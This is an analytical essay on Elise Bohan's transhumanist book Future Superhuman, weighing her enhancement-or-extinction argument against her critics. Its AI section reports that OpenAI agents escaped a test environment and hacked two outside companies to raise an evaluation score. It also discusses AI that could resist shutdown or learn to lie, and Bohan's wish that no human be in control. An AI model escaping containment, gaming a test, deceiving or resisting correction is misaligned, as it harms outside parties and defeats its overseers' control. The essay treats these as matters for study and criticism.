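# Elise Bohan's case for transhumanism in Future Superhuman

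## Who Elise Bohan is and why she thinks the transhuman era has begun

Elise Bohan is an Australian historian who writes about transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and limited intelligence. She wrote a doctoral history of transhumanism at Macquarie University in Sydney and then worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2022 she published *Future Superhuman*, a book for general readers in which she argues that humanity must become more than human this century or risk extinction. Her case starts from the historical claim that this change has already begun. She calls the present century the "transhuman era", a time in which she thinks technology is changing or replacing what makes us human.

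### From literature to Big History

Bohan's background is in the humanities. She has a master's degree in English and a doctorate in Big History, both from Macquarie, according to London Futurists, a discussion group that hosted her in 2022. She first met transhumanism through *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts that machine intelligence will soon exceed human intelligence. In an interview for the bookseller Booktopia, *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022), she traced her interest in AI to learning how fast computing power grows, which is also Kurzweil's favourite theme.

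Big History, or macrohistory, is the study of the past as one story from the origin of the universe to today. The historian David Christian founded the field, and Bohan taught the Macquarie course with him, covering 13.8 billion years, according to Writing NSW's *Elise Bohan*. She also wrote the introduction to *Big History*, which Dorling Kindersley published in 2016. While most historians work on a period or a place, big historians look for patterns that run through cosmic, biological and human change. Christian's version of the story is organized around a few thresholds at which something more complex appears, such as stars, life, farming and the industrial world. At that scale our species looks like one stage in a sequence, and it is natural to ask what the next stage will be.

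In *On becoming posthuman*, an essay for the Australian magazine Griffith Review, Bohan (2019) tells readers that their 185-millionth great-grandparents were fish and that their descendants "will not be human forever". She argues that biological evolution no longer drives most of the change in the biosphere, and that humans, a toolmaking species, have stumbled into that role. She borrows the phrase "mind children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who uses it for intelligent machines that he expects to outgrow the people who build them. She concludes that, barring major setbacks, we will either become superhuman or develop more advanced posthuman life that supersedes us.

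Those two endings are very different, since in the second one nobody reading the essay has a descendant in the ordinary sense. The fish example also supports only part of the argument. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution are good evidence that species change, but not evidence of when ours will, so Bohan needs a separate claim about technology to support her timing. Christian seems to expect a slower change. In an endorsement on Booktopia's *Future Superhuman* page, he describes transhumanism as the idea that humans will take charge of their own evolution "in coming centuries". An endorsement isn't a forecast, but someone can evidently accept the whole Big History frame and be much less specific about the date than Bohan is.

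Christian also supervised her doctorate. *A history of transhumanism* (Bohan, 2018) runs to 414 pages in three parts, and she presents it as the first book-length history of the subject. She begins with forerunners from the Scientific Revolution to the late twentieth century, whom she calls proto-transhumanists, and then describes how the first modern transhumanist movements began and developed. In the last part she argues that transhumanist ideas and technologies are already "fundamental features of the modern world" and that people should take them very seriously because they could do a great deal to shape the future. Here she writes almost as an advocate, and she already claims that the transhuman era has begun, four years before *Future Superhuman*.

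Bohan joined the Future of Humanity Institute in October 2021. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study what its staff called big-picture questions for human civilization. Its researchers helped to establish the study of existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or that civilization collapses and never recovers. They also worked on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue goals that people actually want) and the ethics of human enhancement. Bohan's new colleagues therefore took her themes seriously, though the institute's own long list of key books and papers includes nothing by her. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, the year before she joined. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

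Bohan's public record stops at about the same time. Her latest traceable publication is *The transhuman era*, an essay about AI from May 2023, and Griffith Review's *Elise Bohan* page still places her at the now-defunct institute. In 2022, she had answered "Something very different" when Booktopia asked what she would do next.

### Transhuman, posthuman, superhuman

In *Elise Bohan* (2022), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Bohan dates transhumanism to roughly 1990, when the philosopher Max More, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others began to talk coherently about deliberately using science and technology "to become more and other than human". She compares it with humanism, which relies on cultural tools such as education and the arts to bring out the best in people. Transhumanists want that too, she says, but see no reason to stop there when gene editing and AI are available.

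The 1990 date is debatable. New Books Network's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, a summary of a book by the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, puts the origin of the concept in the mid-twentieth century, and Bohan's thesis starts with the Scientific Revolution. These dates are reasonably compatible if 1990 marks the start of an organised movement and the earlier dates refer to the idea.

Scholars who study transhumanists from outside use more detached language. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology entry calls transhumanism an ideology that developed mainly as an American secular scientific project, and ends by questioning the movement's narrow picture of the posthuman. Jeffrey (2025), in a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, calls it a philosophical worldview that has become a cultural movement, and treats accelerating human evolution as central to it.

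A posthuman is a being, or a way of life, so changed that it no longer counts as human. "Transhuman" describes the transition from human to posthuman. "Superhuman" is Bohan's word for the best kinds of posthuman future, though she admits that she can't describe one. She told Booktopia that a superhuman state would by definition be so far beyond us that our frameworks break down when we try to imagine it. She hopes that sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity and innovation will survive the transition. Because her list consists of traits and doesn't include the human body or the human species, she can speak of preserving what we love about humanity while expecting humans to give way to something else.

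In the same answer she calls superhumanity "the likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for". She is both predicting superhumanity and recommending it. The two claims need different support, because evidence that something is likely is not a reason to want it.

### The book and its three claims

NewSouth Publishing in Sydney released Bohan's *Future Superhuman: Our Transhuman Lives in a Make-or-Break Century*, a 343-page paperback, in 2022. Bohan told Booktopia that she wrote the book she wanted to read. She had hoped that Yuval Noah Harari would explore transhumanism further in *Homo Deus*, his bestseller about the human future, but found his mentions of it cursory. Her intended reader senses that the old norms of work, dating and family are breaking down and wants to know why. Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute, said *Future Superhuman* was the book he wanted to give to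 friends who ask what transhumanism really is.

The book's tone is urgent. UNSW Press's description reads, "We're hurtling towards a superhuman future – or, if we blunder, extinction." Sydney Arts Guide's *Elise Bohan* (2022) complains that the chapter notes are indecipherable to anyone looking for a reference and that there is no index, which is a nuisance in a book that discusses so many other writers.

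In the introduction Bohan lists three claims:

1. We already live in a transhuman era.
2. We need to stay on this course.
3. The transition will probably be rough.

A reader can agree with Bohan that the transhuman era has begun without welcoming it. The columnist Mary Harrington (2023), who thinks it began with the contraceptive Pill, calls for resistance to it.

Bohan spent about a year presenting the book. In April 2022 she spoke to RNZ, and in May she spoke to London Futurists and on a Sydney Writers' Festival panel called "Keeping Tech in Check". She spoke to the FUTURES Podcast (2022) in October and appeared on Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Past and Future of Transhumanism* (2022) in November. In January 2023 she debated Harrington at an event held by the magazine UnHerd, and in February she joined Sandberg and the sociologist Steve Fuller on stage at Kings Place in London for FUTURES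 Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future* (2023).

### Has the era begun?

Bohan's main historical evidence is that most of the great changes in human history fall within the last 250 years, about 0.1 per cent of the time our species has existed. That percentage is about right, since *Homo sapiens* is between 200,000 and 300,000 years old, which makes 250 years between 0.08 and 0.13 per cent of the total.

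Counting the great changes is harder. If we count farming as one change but the telegraph, the telephone, radio and television as four, change will seem to cluster in recent times, partly because we know those times in more detail. Years are also an odd measure, because people make inventions and there are vastly more people now. By the usual estimates, those alive today make up about 7 per cent of everyone ever born, so the last 250 years are far more than 0.1 per cent of human history when measured in lives. Even allowing for both problems, life in 2022 is enormously different from life in 1770, and no earlier period of 250 years comes close to that much change.

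The figure does not prove that the pace is still rising, because it would be the same if the pace had jumped to a much higher level around 1800 and stayed there.

For the rising pace Bohan relies on a picture of technology as a series of overlapping S-curves. A technology on an S-curve improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off near some limit. The usual formula is the logistic function,

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

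where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness of the climb and t₀ is the midpoint. Any one technology that follows this formula will stall. But if a new one takes off before the old one has flattened, the total keeps climbing. Bohan told RNZ that information technology goes through booms and busts in this way and that overall "the progress tends to be pretty steady or accelerate".

"Steady" and "accelerate" describe very different centuries, and overlapping S-curves could produce either. Suppose a new technology arrives every decade and runs its course. If each adds twice as much as the one before, the running total goes 1, 3, 7, 15, which is exponential growth. If each adds the same amount, the total goes 1, 2, 3, 4. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. The outcome depends on how big each new curve is, and the shape of the earlier curves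 doesn't determine that.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's statement that "technological change is exponential" and describes how he treats this "law of accelerating returns" as proof that the Singularity, the point past which technology has changed human life beyond recognition, is inevitable and near. Kurzweil warns that people go wrong by assuming that today's rate of progress will continue. That's a fair warning, but he makes the same kind of assumption when he expects today's rate of *acceleration* to continue.

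Some sceptics deny that technological change is accelerating. *Future Hype*, an older book in O'Reilly's online library, says that people who believe in exponential change "are wrong" and suggests living in the woods for a week to see whether the laptop is what you miss most. That is a good test of how much we depend on old technologies, but it doesn't measure how fast new ones improve. The book's verdict that the internet "isn't that big a deal" also looks wrong now.

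Bohan is more careful than Kurzweil, at least in places. Her remark to RNZ was about information technology, and in the same interview she said that institutions and habits can't change overnight. She gave self-driving cars as an example of a technology that arrived later than people expected. She is less careful elsewhere, as when she told Booktopia that "every model that we have" points to a big paradigm shift this century as computers become smarter than us. Forecasters disagreed widely on that in 2022, so "every" was too strong.

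The other way to challenge Bohan is to accept her claims about technology but question whether being transhuman is new. "So we've been transhuman for a long time," says Leah Heiss, an associate professor, in Monash Lens' *What Happens Next?* (2023), a university podcast. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and Heiss sees only a "slippery, blurry line" between that and transhumanism. The title of Sorgner's book expresses much the same idea. If they are right, the label "the transhuman era" doesn't distinguish this century from earlier ones.

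Bohan replies that speed and degree now differ. This is reasonable in principle, since a large enough difference in degree can justify a new name, as when a village becomes a city. But some of her own examples count against a new era. She reminded RNZ's listeners that antibiotics, Caesarean sections and in vitro fertilisation would once have looked extreme, perhaps inhuman, and that the fierce argument over stem cells in the early 2000s has faded. She expects life extension to meet aversion and perhaps protest too, then quite rapid acceptance. This is a plausible forecast of public opinion, but it fits poorly with her claim that a new era has begun, because it describes the continuity that Heiss and Sorgner point to.

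Bohan comes closer to a real dividing line in *On becoming posthuman*, where she writes that humans have never before faced the possibility of transcending human nature within a single lifetime. That would mark a break, but it is only a possibility, and in *Future Superhuman* she claims that the era has *already* begun. Her examples of what has already happened are mostly about smartphones, work and relationships. These have changed how people live but have done little to the limits of their biology, and she defines the transhumanist project in terms of those limits. She told Booktopia that we are living through a "major evolutionary transition". In biology that phrase normally refers to events such as the step from single cells to bodies, after which units that once reproduced alone could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Nothing on that scale has happened to humans since 1770.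 So her claim is safe if it means that technology is changing human life very fast, but it is still mostly a forecast if it means that people are already transcending human nature.

Past trends give that forecast some support. When a trend has held for decades and its causes are still at work, it will probably continue for a while, and people who predicted that growth in computing power would stall have usually been wrong. The support weakens as the forecast reaches further ahead, because each new S-curve depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. It also weakens when a trend in one field is used to predict progress in another. Computers can become a thousand times faster without adding a year to anyone's life, and nobody has to merge with a faster chip. Bohan therefore also has to argue that people will need to change as machines improve.

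## The central argument: enhancement or extinction

Bohan thinks people must change because, if they don't, they will sooner or later destroy themselves. The publisher's description at UNSW Press gives the short version, in which the only way out of our crises "is up". Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. Our technologies can destroy us.
2. The danger is growing.
3. Brains that evolved for life in the Palaeolithic can't manage that danger for long.
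4. Giving up the technology is not a stable option.
5. So we need more-than-human intelligence.

Bohan argues for the claims about danger and human brains, but she mostly assumes that we can't give the technology up. To reach her conclusion, she must also assume that ordinary human minds, however well organised, would not be enough.

Bohan pictures humanity as a juggler on a ship, keeping nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI in the air, with climate change as the iceberg ahead. The image fits her view that we mainly lack mental capacity. She told Booktopia that we have too many complex global challenges and "not enough bandwidth to solve them", which makes adding intelligence to the world necessary as well as exciting. But the image of a single juggler leaves out cooperation, and people with too much to do usually share the work.

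### How well the premises hold up

Bohan told RNZ that humanity has always been at risk of going extinct like the dinosaurs, but that she now worries more about our own design flaws than about an asteroid. The comparison is sound. Our species has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, so the risk of extinction from natural causes in any one century must be very small. We can't infer the same about nuclear weapons, because people have had them for only about 80 years.

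She also says that we were very lucky to get through the Cold War, but our survival alone can't show that. If the risk of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% a year, we would have had about an even chance of lasting 70 years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would have been about 3%. So our survival is some evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it fits well with a risk of 1% a year, which no sensible person would choose to run.

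She argues that the danger is growing because people may soon be able to engineer new pathogens cheaply, and are building advanced AI at the same time. The cost of making a pathogen matters because it affects how many groups could do it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needed a large industrial programme to get them. If thousands of small groups could start a pandemic, a single reckless group would be enough to cause one.

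Climate change is Bohan's best evidence of human incompetence, since we had decades of warning, but it is a weaker example of an extinction risk because it is probably the least likely of her threats to kill everyone. Engineered pandemics and AI could more plausibly do so, but we have much less evidence of how people handle them.

In a chapter called "Unfit custodians of the future", Bohan blames our failings largely on brains that evolved for the Palaeolithic, which ended in Europe about 11,700 years ago. She told RNZ that we are not really designed to operate at a global scale or to handle global diplomacy well. In a mostly hostile review, *AI, AI, Oh??*, Neil Mudford answers that we no longer live as people did in the Palaeolithic and have adapted to ways of life we invented. Bohan can accept this and keep her argument, because people adapted to farming and cities by trial and error over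 many generations, which isn't possible if an error causes extinction.

Bohan has a harder time explaining why the same brains get such different results. Britain roughly halved the emissions produced on its own territory between 1990 and 2022 (partly by importing more of its goods), while emissions in many other countries rose. Governments cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. None of this required changing human brains. Bohan could rightly reply that 12,000 warheads are still plenty. But the evidence supports only the claim that people are bad at dealing with slow, global threats, and her argument needs the much stronger claim that they can't become good enough at it while remaining human.

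Bohan could make a decent case that giving up the technology wouldn't work. A country that renounces a powerful technology is exposed to countries that keep it, and the knowledge doesn't go away. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. But people do sometimes leave a particular technology alone for decades. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. The choice between "up" and extinction omits the option of forgoing or delaying the few most dangerous inventions without abandoning advanced technology altogether.

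According to Griffith Review's summary of her 2023 essay, Bohan compares the story of the transhuman era to creation myths and says it lends itself to tales that set destruction against a kind of "salvation". That description also fits her own book, *Future Superhuman*.

Bohan ends the chapter on unfit custodians by saying that we need help from minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own", and that inventing them is our most crucial task this century. Even if AI could supply such judgement, Mudford sees a contradiction, because if humans invent their rescuers, they will have saved themselves after all.

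However, it is not always contradictory to expect people who can't trust themselves to arrange their own safeguards. A gambler who can't resist a casino can still give his bank card to a friend, and getting one decision right may be easier than staying careful forever. The comparison supports Bohan only if the step she proposes is reasonably safe.

### A worked example

How safe the transition has to be depends on how dangerous it is to stay as we are, and simple arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. The figures below are an illustration and are not Bohan's. If p is the yearly risk of extinction and r is a one-off risk from the transition, the total risk over T years is

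1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)^T.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2% if we stay as we are, and becoming superhuman would cut it to 0.02% but carry a 20% chance of killing everyone during the transition. The table adds two alternatives. In one, ordinary reforms halve the yearly risk. In the other, people spend 50 years making the transition safer and reduce its one-off risk to 5%.

| Course | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
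|---|---|---|
| Stay as we are | 18% | 86% |
| Transition now | 22% | 35% |
| Ordinary reforms only | 10% | 63% |
| Transition after 50 years | 15% | 29% |

An immediate transition gives us worse odds of surviving a century than staying as we are, but much better odds of surviving a millennium. The odds are equal at about 124 years. Over a century, the transition is worth making only if its one-off risk is below about 16%. Over a millennium, the limit rises to about 84%, so someone who cares only about the odds a thousand years from now should accept a transition that will probably kill everyone. Most people alive today would reasonably object, since they would bear all of that risk and nearly all the benefit would go to people born much later.

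Bohan's claim that the danger is growing makes a large difference. If the yearly risk starts at 0.2% and grows by a fiftieth each year, the risk of staying as we are reaches about 47% over the century, and an immediate transition becomes safer within a lifetime or so. But with the table's figures, a delayed transition is safer than an immediate one over both periods, so a good argument for becoming superhuman eventually doesn't show that we should do it this century.

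Bohan's low opinion of human judgement also implies a higher risk on both sides of the comparison. The worse people are at handling dangerous technology, the riskier it is to stay as we are. But the same people would have to manage the transition, so its one-off risk is higher too.

### Enhanced humans or other minds

The totals in the table also depend on who has to survive. Bohan writes in the book's opening pages that everything that makes us human is "poised to be transformed or superseded". People transformed by technology live on with better health, longer lives or sharper minds, whereas people superseded by other minds are gone or no longer in charge, though those minds may flourish.

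Bohan writes about enhancing humans by merging with AI and rewriting our biology, but also about inventing better minds than ours, which need not involve changing anyone. Later she predicts a "post-biological" future in which our minds and bodies are digital. This counts as enhancement only if a digital version of a person is still that person, and philosophers have never agreed on whether it is.

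Bohan has been blunter in interviews, telling the Guardian that in the best case "humans are done" by 2100, while intelligence goes on. Her list of traits worth preserving is consistent with this view, because machines with no human ancestors could in principle have all of them. She also told Booktopia that the fate of "earth-originating-intelligent-life" hangs in the balance. Bostrom's definition of existential risk uses nearly the same phrase, and under it the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carry on.

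Mudford asks whether handing control to a superior AI species would save humanity. He expects that we would become its servants or disappear, and he points out that no species has ever actively promoted its own replacement. This succeeds as an objection to the choice between enhancement and extinction. If humans will be gone by 2100 even in the best case, then both options include human extinction, and anyone who counts only human survival should put the risk of that transition at 100%. Bohan can still say that minds matter more than species, but then she is asking readers to accept a controversial view about what has value, which fear of extinction gives them no reason to accept.

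Her timetable also makes enhancement harder to rely on. A child born with edited genes in 2035 would be 40 in 2075, and one generation of unusually wise adults might not be enough to change how governments behave. Longer lives might help, since people who expect to be alive in 200 years have more reason to care about long-term consequences, but that would also take time. If the danger is as urgent as she believes, machines are the only kind of greater intelligence likely to arrive soon enough, so the urgency of her argument favours replacing humans over enhancing them.

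Other transhumanists want to stop well short of that. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, James Hughes (2026) returns to the bioethicist Nick Agar, whose 2010 book attacked Hughes, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. Agar argued that our values depend on what we are, so we have no reason to want capacities that would turn us into something else. He also warned that radically enhanced beings would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we would live under a power we couldn't understand.

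Hughes thinks this is a weak argument against enhancing people gradually and a strong one against building "completely alien machine minds". Eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what bodies can do without creating a new species with separate interests. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy for ageing is still someone's daughter, and still votes and pays taxes. Enhanced people would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. He says superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and are opaque even to their makers.

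He shares much of Bohan's outlook but rejects the idea that we should welcome our successors. He doesn't object out of sentiment about the human species. He has argued for decades that moral status should depend on sentience and consciousness, and he calls the line between human and posthuman arbitrary. He would admit machines to the political community if they could live with us in rough equality, under moral codes that each side understands, and only after they had earned our trust.

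Hughes's position has its own difficulty, because many small enhancements could add up to beings as strange as the ones Agar feared, especially if only the rich can afford them. Hughes half concedes this when he describes billionaires as hostile posthumans who are already among us. His answer is democratic control. Bohan, by contrast, told RNZ that she would rather have people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos at the helm of some of this technology than Jacinda Ardern, Boris Johnson or Angela Merkel, because the businessmen understand what they are unleashing. But Merkel has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, and the limits of Palaeolithic brains apply to Musk and Bezos as well as to politicians.

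The dispute has since become much more public. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

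*Blank and Pitiless*, Frodeman's (2020) review of Steve Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations*, describes Fuller as agnostic between improving the human body and leaving it behind for AI. But in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, Fuller criticises Sorgner for favouring biomedical enhancement and dismissing the hopes of those who look to AI. He thinks this will probably put Sorgner on the wrong side of history, a prediction that leaves open whether the side that wins ought to. The programme for Fuller's FUTURES Podcast panel with Bohan and Sandberg listed existential risk and the difference between transhumanism and posthumanism among its topics. Fuller later reviewed Bohan's book in the journal Prometheus in November 2023, under the title *Elise Bohan, Future Superhuman* (Fuller, 2023).

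### Tone and reception

In her preface, Bohan says she expects resistance. She invites the "bravest" readers to ask whether fear lies beneath their discomfort, and whether fear, "rather than righteousness", makes them want to dismiss or deride her. She predicts that others will reject her ideas only because she presents them in a way that challenges what they already believe. She adds that she is "all ears to solid counterarguments and counterevidence".

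Mudford doesn't believe her. He complains that she attacks her critics before hearing their criticisms, which makes anyone who disagrees look timid or narrow-minded. This is a little unfair to the preface, where she asks readers to consider whether they are afraid and suggests that both sides may have a point. But he is right that the question about fear doesn't help her case. A frightened person can still have a good objection, and some fears are justified. Bohan herself wants readers to be afraid of nuclear war and engineered plagues, so she can't treat fear as a sign of error only when people fear being replaced.

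Bohan repeatedly calls human bodies "meatsacks" and human brains "ape-brains". Mudford finds this provocative and amusing up to a point, but he thinks she means to belittle, which he considers a strange way to win readers over when "100 per cent of those readers are human". "Ape-brain" is at least shorthand for her argument about evolution, but "meatsack" is harder to defend, because being made of flesh has little to do with being short-sighted or tribal. Her publisher presents the bluntness as a virtue, calling the book "starkly honest".

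The endorsements are warm, though several come from people close to her, including her doctoral supervisor Christian and her colleague Sandberg. The retailer Mighty Ape also lists endorsements from Rob Brooks and Tim Dunlop, who had both also published books with NewSouth. The writer Mark Roeder calls the book "an intellectual tour de force" on its Booktopia page. Most of the praise is for the writing and the questions she raises, but one endorser quoted by UNSW Press is "inclined to agree" with her argument that our survival depends on integrating ourselves with robotics and AI.

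Independent reviewers were less enthusiastic. The critic at Sydney Arts Guide calls it "an odd book" that switches between chatty personal stories and academics' predictions, and says that some of its supposedly new ideas are thousands of years old. The critic also finds the transhumanist movement very white and Western, and asks whether Bohan consulted anyone in Papua New Guinea before generalising about how much men and women spend on their looks. Mudford agrees with Bohan that humanity urgently needs to face its existential problems and do something revolutionary about them. But he concludes that her proposals "do not survive any sort of critical analysis", and that she doesn't develop them far enough or test them herself.

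## Artificial intelligence as remedy and as danger

Mudford spends the longest part of his review on AI, which has two roles in Bohan's argument. She expects it to supply the judgement that humans lack, but she also counts unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values or interests) among the threats humans need saving from. She told RNZ that AI might do humanity more good, or more harm, than anything before it.

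### What AI is supposed to fix

Bohan told Booktopia that it is a mistake to think of AI as a cute chatbot. She compares it to electricity, and expects it to run in trade networks, hospitals, research centres and homes until people barely notice it. That was a good forecast. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies.

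She also expected AI to speed up research. Her examples for RNZ included new drugs, new industrial materials, and new methods of farming and geoengineering. Amodei reports gains in biology, physics and mathematics similar to those in coding.

Mudford doubts that a shortage of ideas is our problem. He says we have known for decades that we should cut carbon and methane emissions but lacked the will to do it, partly because so many people profit from fossil fuels and agriculture. This is a good objection to AI as an adviser, but it's weaker against AI as an inventor, because an invention can reduce the will needed to solve a problem. A government that won't make voters pay extra for clean power may build it once it costs less than coal. Nuclear weapons are a harder problem, since states keep them on purpose and no new material will change that.

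When the problem really is a lack of will, AI can help only by persuading people or by making decisions for them. Bohan seems to mean something like the second when she calls for minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own". Mudford is puzzled that she wants to put AI into people's bodies or build a new species out of it. If she wants advice, he says, a few supercomputers could provide it.

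Bohan expects AI to make us much richer too. She told RNZ that intelligent systems running finance and corporate administration would generate so much wealth that people would no longer need nine-to-five jobs. Governments could then afford a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She is right that growth would make such a payment more affordable. If the population stays the same, a payment that costs 20% of national income today will cost 10% once that income has doubled.

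But the politicians whom Bohan doesn't trust with AI still have to collect the money and hand it out. She also told Booktopia that she expects economic growth to stop depending on human labour. Workers have won a share of past growth partly because employers needed them and they could go on strike. If Bohan is right, they will lose that leverage when they need it most.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for his scepticism about AI and productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace about 10% of jobs within a decade, which is well short of the end of work. Anthropic's own proposals, which Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), include capital accounts, tax incentives, a bigger safety net and wage insurance. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one, so it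 assumes that most of them will find another.

### Better minds that nobody can describe

Bohan also thinks AI is a danger because it may develop values incompatible with ours. She warned RNZ that machines often make decisions in ways that don't match human thinking and that we can't fully reverse-engineer. In the book she quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who says that "the good guys have to get it right on the first try". He adds that other people are meanwhile working on the easier problem of building AI without regard to safety.

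Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. Yudkowsky worries that this stops working once a machine is much more capable than its makers, because the machine could prevent them from switching it off or correcting it. Tests on weaker systems might not help, since a system that can't escape gives little evidence about how it would behave if it could.

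If Yudkowsky is right, the most important question for Bohan's plan is how to make the first such machine safe. But in her introduction she sets aside superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) as beyond the "event horizon", her metaphor for the point past which the future is too different from the present for us to imagine.

It is reasonable for Bohan to admit that she can't imagine a superintelligent mind, but the rescue she proposes depends on one. She could reply that more modest AI would be enough. That would leave humans in charge, however, and she has spent a whole chapter arguing that they are unfit for it. An AI powerful enough to take over the decisions would be the kind of mind she declines to discuss.

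Mudford credits Bohan with recognising that we would have to build altruistic AI, dedicated to the best outcomes for humanity. But this only states the goal, and he finds her explanations of how AI will help "sketchy". He also complains that she never specifies which kind of AI she means. Nobody had a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence in 2022, and it would be unfair to expect one from a historian writing for general readers. Still, unlike most writers on AI, Bohan offers it as humanity's way out, so she has less excuse for leaving the problem open.

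Even Bohan's description of the minds we need mostly lists faults they wouldn't have, such as tribalism and self-interest. An AI could lack every vice we inherited from the Palaeolithic and still pursue a goal that is terrible for us. It may also have those vices, because companies train AI on human writing. Sarah Wilson, an Australian writer who interviewed Bohan in 2022, argues in *Why are we doing AI?* that the technology reflects the rich white men who dominate the internet.

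It would also be hard to check whether a machine had the right values. An interview with the head of Yudkowsky's institute on the podcast Clearer Thinking raised the question of how we could tell whether a system is safe or only outwardly obedient if we can't reliably inspect its goals.

### Passing for human and breaking out

Mudford thought in 2022 that AI was nowhere near good enough for Bohan's purposes. As evidence he wrote, in a claim now out of date, that no computer had passed the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

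Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simpler version in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version that Mudford describes. Participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. A model that seemed as human as a person would be chosen 50% of the time. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen 23% of the time.

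Mudford treats passing the Turing test as a sign of general intelligence, but GPT-4.5's success doesn't quite show that. Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment found that style and social and emotional cues mattered more than traditional intelligence. So the success removes one of Mudford's reasons for dismissing Bohan, but it doesn't show that AI has the judgement Bohan wants from it.

The result gives some support to another of his objections, that a capable AI would learn to lie. He says that human children learn to lie at about three, and that a machine that learns freely from experience would soon discover how useful lying is, even if it started out altruistic. He goes too far when he says that an AI that didn't turn to lying wouldn't deserve to count as generally intelligent, since plenty of adults know how to lie and mostly don't. But GPT-4.5 did convince people that it was human when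 instructed to, and its makers' good intentions would be no protection if a later system did the same for its own purposes.

In a more worrying case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

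The agents in that account took a route to their target that their makers hadn't intended, and they needn't have hated anyone to do so. This is close to the danger Bohan describes. The account gives less support to her hope that greater intelligence will bring better judgement, because breaking into two companies to do well on a test is pretty myopic.

The incident was also survivable. People found out, and OpenAI could stop and try again, which is how engineers are supposed to learn. This is a reason to worry less about Yudkowsky's warning only if the lessons from such failures carry over to much more capable systems, which might instead fail in new ways or hide their failures better.

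### Who gets to decide

Bohan told RNZ that she prefers technologists to politicians because technologists better understand what they are releasing. In 2022 she expressed doubts about regulation to the Guardian and said that ideally no human would be in control. This last view follows from her low opinion of human judgement, but it can't settle who decides now, because people have to choose which AI to trust, and when, before any AI can take charge.

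Wilson complains that the public was "not consulted on this before the train took off". In her description of the interview, transhumanists treat the moral questions as moot because the train has already left the station. By one listener's account, Bohan worried in the interview that if frightened people put themselves first during the transition, they might deny trillions of future people a good life. She reportedly also said that big business and governments would have to shape the technology together, which is more moderate than what she told RNZ.

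The appeal to future people doesn't answer Wilson, because if AI kills everyone, those trillions will never live. Concern for them is at least as good a reason for caution. Bohan could more plausibly say that inventors have never asked permission, and that nobody voted on the smartphone. But nobody thought the smartphone might end the human species, and she thinks AI might. There is some evidence of what people would say if asked. In October 2025 the organisers of a statement against superintelligence proposed a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In their polling 64% agreed, and 5% supported the status quo. The gap is large, though campaigners choose the wording of their own polls.

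In *Why are we doing AI?*, Wilson returns to the subject without naming Bohan. She rejects the answer that AI is inevitable. She also responds to the argument that we need AI to solve problems too complex for humans, which is essentially Bohan's. She says this would be a fine answer if the leaders of AI companies were prioritizing those problems, but she thinks they aren't.

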